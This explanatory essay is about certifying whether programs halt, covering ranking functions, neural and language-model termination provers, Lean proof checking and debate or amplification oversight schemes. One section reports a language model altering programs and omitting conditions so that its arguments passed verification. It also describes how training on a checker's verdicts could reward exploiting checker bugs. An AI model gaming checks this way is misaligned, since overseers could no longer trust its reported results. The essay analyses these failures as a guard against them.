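Testing a predictor on rewritten programs gives a rough estimate of how often it is wrong, but can't show whether its answer about one new program is right. A checker can show that if the predictor supplies a certificate with its answer. In the simplest arrangement, the system returns the answer if the checker accepts the certificate and "unknown" if not. If the checker is sound, every "halts" or "does not halt" the system returns is true, whatever the network has learned, but for some programs it returns only "unknown".

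### Finished runs, ranking functions and recurrent sets

For one program on one input, a finished run is a certificate of halting. For a countdown from 10, the run is the list 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0. A checker confirms that each number is one less than the number before it and that the program stops at 0. But the list is as long as the run, so writing it out would be impractical for a countdown from a quadrillion.

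A ranking function can replace the list with a short argument that covers all inputs. It is the kind of shrinking quantity that Li and colleagues asked language models to find. If the quantity starts at 50, falls by at least 1 on every pass and can't go below 0, the loop makes at most 50 passes. For the countdown, the counter is a ranking function.

In *Neural Termination Analysis*, Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021) give a loop that needs a less obvious ranking function. The loop adds 1 to x for as long as x is less than y or less than z. The quantity −x falls on every pass, but it has no lower bound that works for every starting value. The quantity y + z − x has the same problem, because z can start at any negative number. Their ranking function adds two gaps, y − x and z − x, and counts a negative gap as 0. If x, y and z start at 5, −3 and 10, the sum is 0 + 5, and the next five passes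 bring it down to 0. Whenever the loop continues, at least one gap is above 0. Adding 1 to x shortens that gap by 1 and cannot lengthen the other, so the sum falls on every pass.

A *recurrent set* can certify that a program runs forever. It is a set of states that the program reaches and then never leaves, and none of them is a halting state. For the loop that starts with x at 9 and subtracts 2 until x is 0, the odd numbers form a recurrent set. The loop starts in the set because 9 is odd, stays there because subtracting 2 from an odd number gives another odd number, and never halts because 0 is not odd. This holds even if x is a 32-bit integer that wraps around, since wrapping changes x by an even amount. If a program takes inputs, the certificate must also name an input that leads into the set. In the termination contest, language models had to supply graphs that serve the same purpose,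 and about 41% of GPT-5's graphs passed.

### Which true answers have a certificate

Every loop that always ends has a ranking function, the number of passes left, and every run that never ends has a recurrent set, the states it goes through. But a proof that this number falls with each pass, or that the run can't leave the set, may be missing. If ZFC is consistent, the states of the program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC form a recurrent set, but a checker could confirm this only by confirming that ZFC is consistent.

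For any fixed sound checker, the position is as follows:

| True answer | Usual certificate | Can the checker confirm every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Halts on this input | A finished run | Yes, if it accepts finished runs |
| Runs forever on this input | A recurrent set, with a proof | No |
| Halts on every input | A ranking function, with a proof | No |
| Runs forever on some input | An input and a recurrent set, with a proof | No |

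The second row follows from the undecidability of halting, because a method for confirming every case of non-halting would make halting decidable. The last row follows from the second, because a program that ignores its input runs forever on some input exactly when it never halts.

No checker can confirm every program that halts on every input and no others. Suppose one could. We could then list the confirmed programs as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on by trying all possible certificates. Let program d take a number n, run pₙ on n, and return 1 more than the result, treating any result that isn't a number as 0. Since d halts on every input, it must be on the list, perhaps as p₇₀. On input 70, d would then have to return 1 more than its own result, which is impossible.

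Even when a "halts" answer has a certificate, the certificate may be too long to write out or check in practice. Nobody could write out the full run of the record-holding six-state machine, for example, though there is a short proof that it halts. Such short proofs do not always exist. If there were a computable bound on the length of the shortest acceptable certificate for halting programs of n bits, we could decide halting by checking every possible certificate up to that length.

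### What the network contributes is speed

A certificate is a finite text, so an exhaustive search that feeds every possible text to the checker, shortest first, would eventually reach any certificate that a network could propose. This search would therefore eventually settle every program that a network combined with the same fixed checker can settle.

The search, however, is too slow to be practical. The ranking function for the loop with three variables, "max(y-x,0)+max(z-x,0)", has 21 characters. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about 2 × 10^27 texts of that length, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 60 billion years. Conventional tools are much faster because they search only a few standard forms, such as sums of variables with unknown coefficients. A network can guess a form that nobody has built into a tool. When time is limited, a faster search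 settles more programs.

The network could go beyond exhaustive search only by changing the checker. It might propose a new axiom, such as "ZFC is consistent", which would let the checker confirm that the search for a contradiction in ZFC runs forever. But the old checker can't confirm the new axiom, so people would have to judge whether to accept it. If the axiom were false, the new checker could accept false answers.

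### Training a network to be the certificate

Giacobbe and colleagues used a neural network as the ranking function itself. They ran a program on sample inputs, recorded its variables at the start of each pass, and trained a small network on pairs of successive records. The network is designed so that its output can't go below 0, so training only has to make the output fall. If the required drop is 1, a fall from 5 to 4.5 gives a loss of 0.5 for that pair, and a fall of 1 or more gives a loss of 0.

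A low loss, even on held-out examples, shows only that the output falls on the sampled runs. To cover all runs, Giacobbe and colleagues translated the program and the network into a logical formula and gave it to an SMT solver, a tool that determines whether formulas about numbers can be true. If the solver shows that no possible pass breaks the rule, the network is a ranking function and the program terminates. If the check fails, the result is inconclusive.

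With seven neurons and 1,000 sample runs per program, the method proved termination for an average of 97.2 out of 124 programs. Two conventional tools, AProVE and Ultimate, proved it for 102 and 96. The total makes the networks look slightly better than they are because the researchers wrote 14 of the programs to bring out differences between the tools, and the networks solved 13 of those while AProVE solved 3. On the 110 programs from existing collections, the networks averaged 84.2 and AProVE solved 98. All 124 programs terminate, because the researchers left out non-terminating ones, which have no ranking function.

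Some of the failures came from the checker. In one loop, j starts equal to i, and while i is below 100, each pass adds 1 to i and copies the result into j. A network trained only on runs of this loop can't distinguish i from j, so it may learn the ranking function 100 − j, which is correct for every state the loop can reach. But the checker also tests states the loop can't reach, such as i = 0 and j = 50, from which the next pass would set j to 1 and raise 100 − j from 50 to 99. It therefore rejects the function unless someone supplies the fact that i and j are always equal.

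This differs from training on halting labels. Each network learns about one program from runs of that program, and training starts again for the next program. The network doesn't learn what makes programs halt in general, and the method works without that knowledge.

### Language models that propose and repair

A language model can propose a ranking function for a new program without being trained on that program's runs. Li and colleagues' 2026 system prompts a model for a ranking function and checks the result. If the check fails, the system sends the model the reason and prompts it again, up to six attempts in total. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it found valid ranking functions for 333 of 358 terminating single-loop programs. PROTON, the 2026 contest winner, proved termination for 311 of the same programs. Together, the two tools proved termination for 346.

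The checker finds errors in the model's proposals, and the model corrects them. For the loop that subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y, one proposal was that −y falls first and x − 2 falls after that. The checker found a counterexample in which x and y are both 1. In that case, the loop makes another pass although −y and x − 2 are already below 0. The model then changed x − 2 to x, which is correct.

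A second attempt settled 19 programs that the first had not, and a third settled another 10. On a subset of 170 programs, the system solved only six fewer when the checker rejected the model's proposals without explaining why. So most of the gain came from good first guesses and the chance to try again.

Here too, the checker accounted for some of the failures. Of the nine unsolved programs in the subset, five had proposals that the checker could not verify within a minute. Given ten minutes, it verified three of the five.

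### Theorem proving

The largest trial of this arrangement is in mathematics. Whether a statement has a proof in a fixed formal system is semi-decidable, because a program can go through all possible proofs and halt if it finds one that proves the statement. Finding a proof therefore certifies that this program halts. In systems strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

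Lean is a language in which people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs as code. According to de Moura's *Lean* (2026), Lean proofs depend on a small trusted core program, and people can export them for independent checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers over a sign error, none of which came with Lean code. Exhaustive search would eventually have found every proof that Lean accepted, but not within any useful time.

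A Lean proof establishes the statement written in the code, which may differ from the statement in the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes Xena's count that the Lean code for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. OpenAI had described the files only as code that goes with the papers.

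The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean display a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The theorem is true, but the proof was invalid. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Checking an exported proof with a second, independently written program guards against bugs like this one, but it does not catch a valid proof of the wrong statement, which every correct checker will accept.

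Xena concludes that Lean code provides important evidence, but AI-written code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. As of mid-November 2026, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

### Training on a checker's verdicts

Developers can also use a checker during training. The network outputs an answer and a certificate, and this output receives a reward if the checker accepts it. The training software then adjusts the weights to make accepted outputs more likely.

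A proof tool can label only the programs its own search can solve, whereas a checker can confirm a certificate that no tool has found. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the language model solved four programs that none of the four conventional tools they examined could solve. A network trained on a checker's verdicts could therefore become better than any existing source of labels.

A network trained with an external checker still doesn't learn halting. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, a proof tool settled 840 and left 160 undecided. If the checker can't confirm any answer about those 160, the network gets no reward for correct answers about them, so training doesn't favor those answers. The reward depends on whether the checker accepts a certificate for the answer within its time limit. This is another decidable proxy, because one could try every certificate short enough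 for the checker to read in time. If the checker is sound, the proxy differs from the halting function only by leaving some programs undecided.

A flawed checker also accepts some false answers, so training rewards those too. Suppose valid proofs can get answers accepted for 100 of 1,000 hard programs, while a trick that exploits a bug in the checker works for all 1,000. Each use of the trick earns the same reward as a valid proof, so a network that finds it can earn ten times as much in total. The network would then get a perfect score on a test that uses the same checker.

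The altered programs and incomplete arguments that Li and colleagues caught show how such tricks can arise. When the model gave a valid argument about an altered program, the verification tool found no error, and only a separate comparison with the original code revealed the change. In one of the incomplete arguments, the model left out the condition that x must decrease once y is positive. A loop that adds y to x from that point on would satisfy the remaining conditions and run forever.

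Li and colleagues had not trained the model on these verdicts, so it made these slips or shortcuts without being rewarded for them. Training that rewarded only acceptance by the verification tool could have reinforced both. For termination, the remedy is fairly easy, since a program can compare two texts and check a fixed list of conditions. Guarding against a mis-stated specification is much harder for a property like "never harms the user", because nobody has a complete list of conditions to compare it with.

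### People as checkers

Several proposals for training AI systems make a person the checker and use models to help them judge answers too hard to check alone. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and the person picks a winner. In *amplification*, the person splits a question into smaller ones, a model answers those, and the model learns to imitate the combined result. *AI safety via market making* describes a third scheme, in which one model predicts the person's final view and another looks for arguments that would move that view as far as possible from the prediction.

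In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger (2020) lists the hardest problems that such schemes are known to handle in an idealised setting. In this setting, the person can do exactly what a polynomial-time algorithm can, and the models do perfectly on their training objective, however much computation that takes. A scheme handles a class of problems if the person has a strategy that makes every such model answer all of them correctly.

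| Scheme | Problems it can handle |
|---|---|
| Imitating the person | P: solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE: solvable with polynomial memory |
| Amplification, market making | EXP: solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP: "yes" answers have certificates checkable in exponential time |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | R: all decidable problems |

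Pointers are references to texts of any length, which the person can open a small piece at a time.

The proof for amplification shows why the list includes only decidable problems. To find out what a machine does by step 2^1000, the person asks the model for the machine's state at that step. The person answers any question about step i by asking the model about step i − 1 and working out a single move. At step 0, the answer is the starting state. A model that agrees with the person on every question must therefore be right at step 0, then at step 1, and so on up to step 2^1000. The questions stay short because 2^1000 takes only 1,001 bits to write.

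This strategy tests a model on whether a program halts within T steps, for an enormous T. The person has to choose T before asking, and no computable rule gives a T large enough for every program. With pointers, the person can drop the limit and ask for the machine's final result from its current state, which must match the final result from its next state. If the machine stops, the chain of questions ends at a state whose answer is obvious, and that answer determines all the others. The chain has no end for a machine that never stops, such as the contradiction search if ZFC is consistent. A model could then answer "it will halt" at every state, or "it won't" at every state, without contradicting itself, so the training objective would not favor the true answer.

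Hubinger's results are lower bounds on what each scheme can do, so stronger results are possible. Debate can go beyond decidable problems if the debaters may commit to a record of unlimited length and point to any entry in it. A debater who says that a program halts must lay out the whole run, and the opponent must point to a false step. The human judge compares a few neighbouring entries and declares a winner. If both debaters play perfectly, the first wins exactly when the program halts. But no program can play this game perfectly. Two debaters that always finish would, together with the judge, form a predictor that always answers, and every such predictor has a contrary program that does the opposite of what it predicts.

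### Two entangled provers

In *MIP\* = RE* (2020), Ji, Natarajan and colleagues proved that a verifier can confirm that a program halts without looking at its run. The verifier is a polynomial-time program that puts one question to each of two provers. The provers have unlimited computing power and can't communicate, but they share entangled quantum particles, whose measurement results can be correlated in ways that no prearranged plan could match. If the program halts, the provers have a strategy that passes the test every time. If it doesn't halt, no strategy passes with a probability above 1/2, so 20 passes in a row would happen by luck less than once in a million tries. The paper is named after its general result, that the problems such provers can help to verify are exactly the semi-decidable ones. *Halting Is Poly-Time Quantum Provable* (2020) points out that the verifier's time depends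 on the length of the input and not on how long the program runs. The provers, however, need more entanglement as the running time grows. The theorem makes certificates of halting quick to check, but it doesn't provide certificates for programs that run forever.

A related result does cover those programs. Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, proved that if entanglement follows a more general mathematical model, the problems that two provers can help to verify are those whose "no" cases an algorithm can confirm in finite time. Non-halting is one of these problems. Nobody knows whether nature allows correlations that only the more general model permits. A game could in theory reveal them, but Lin considers the experiment impractical because the game's sets of questions and answers have a size of around 10^20.
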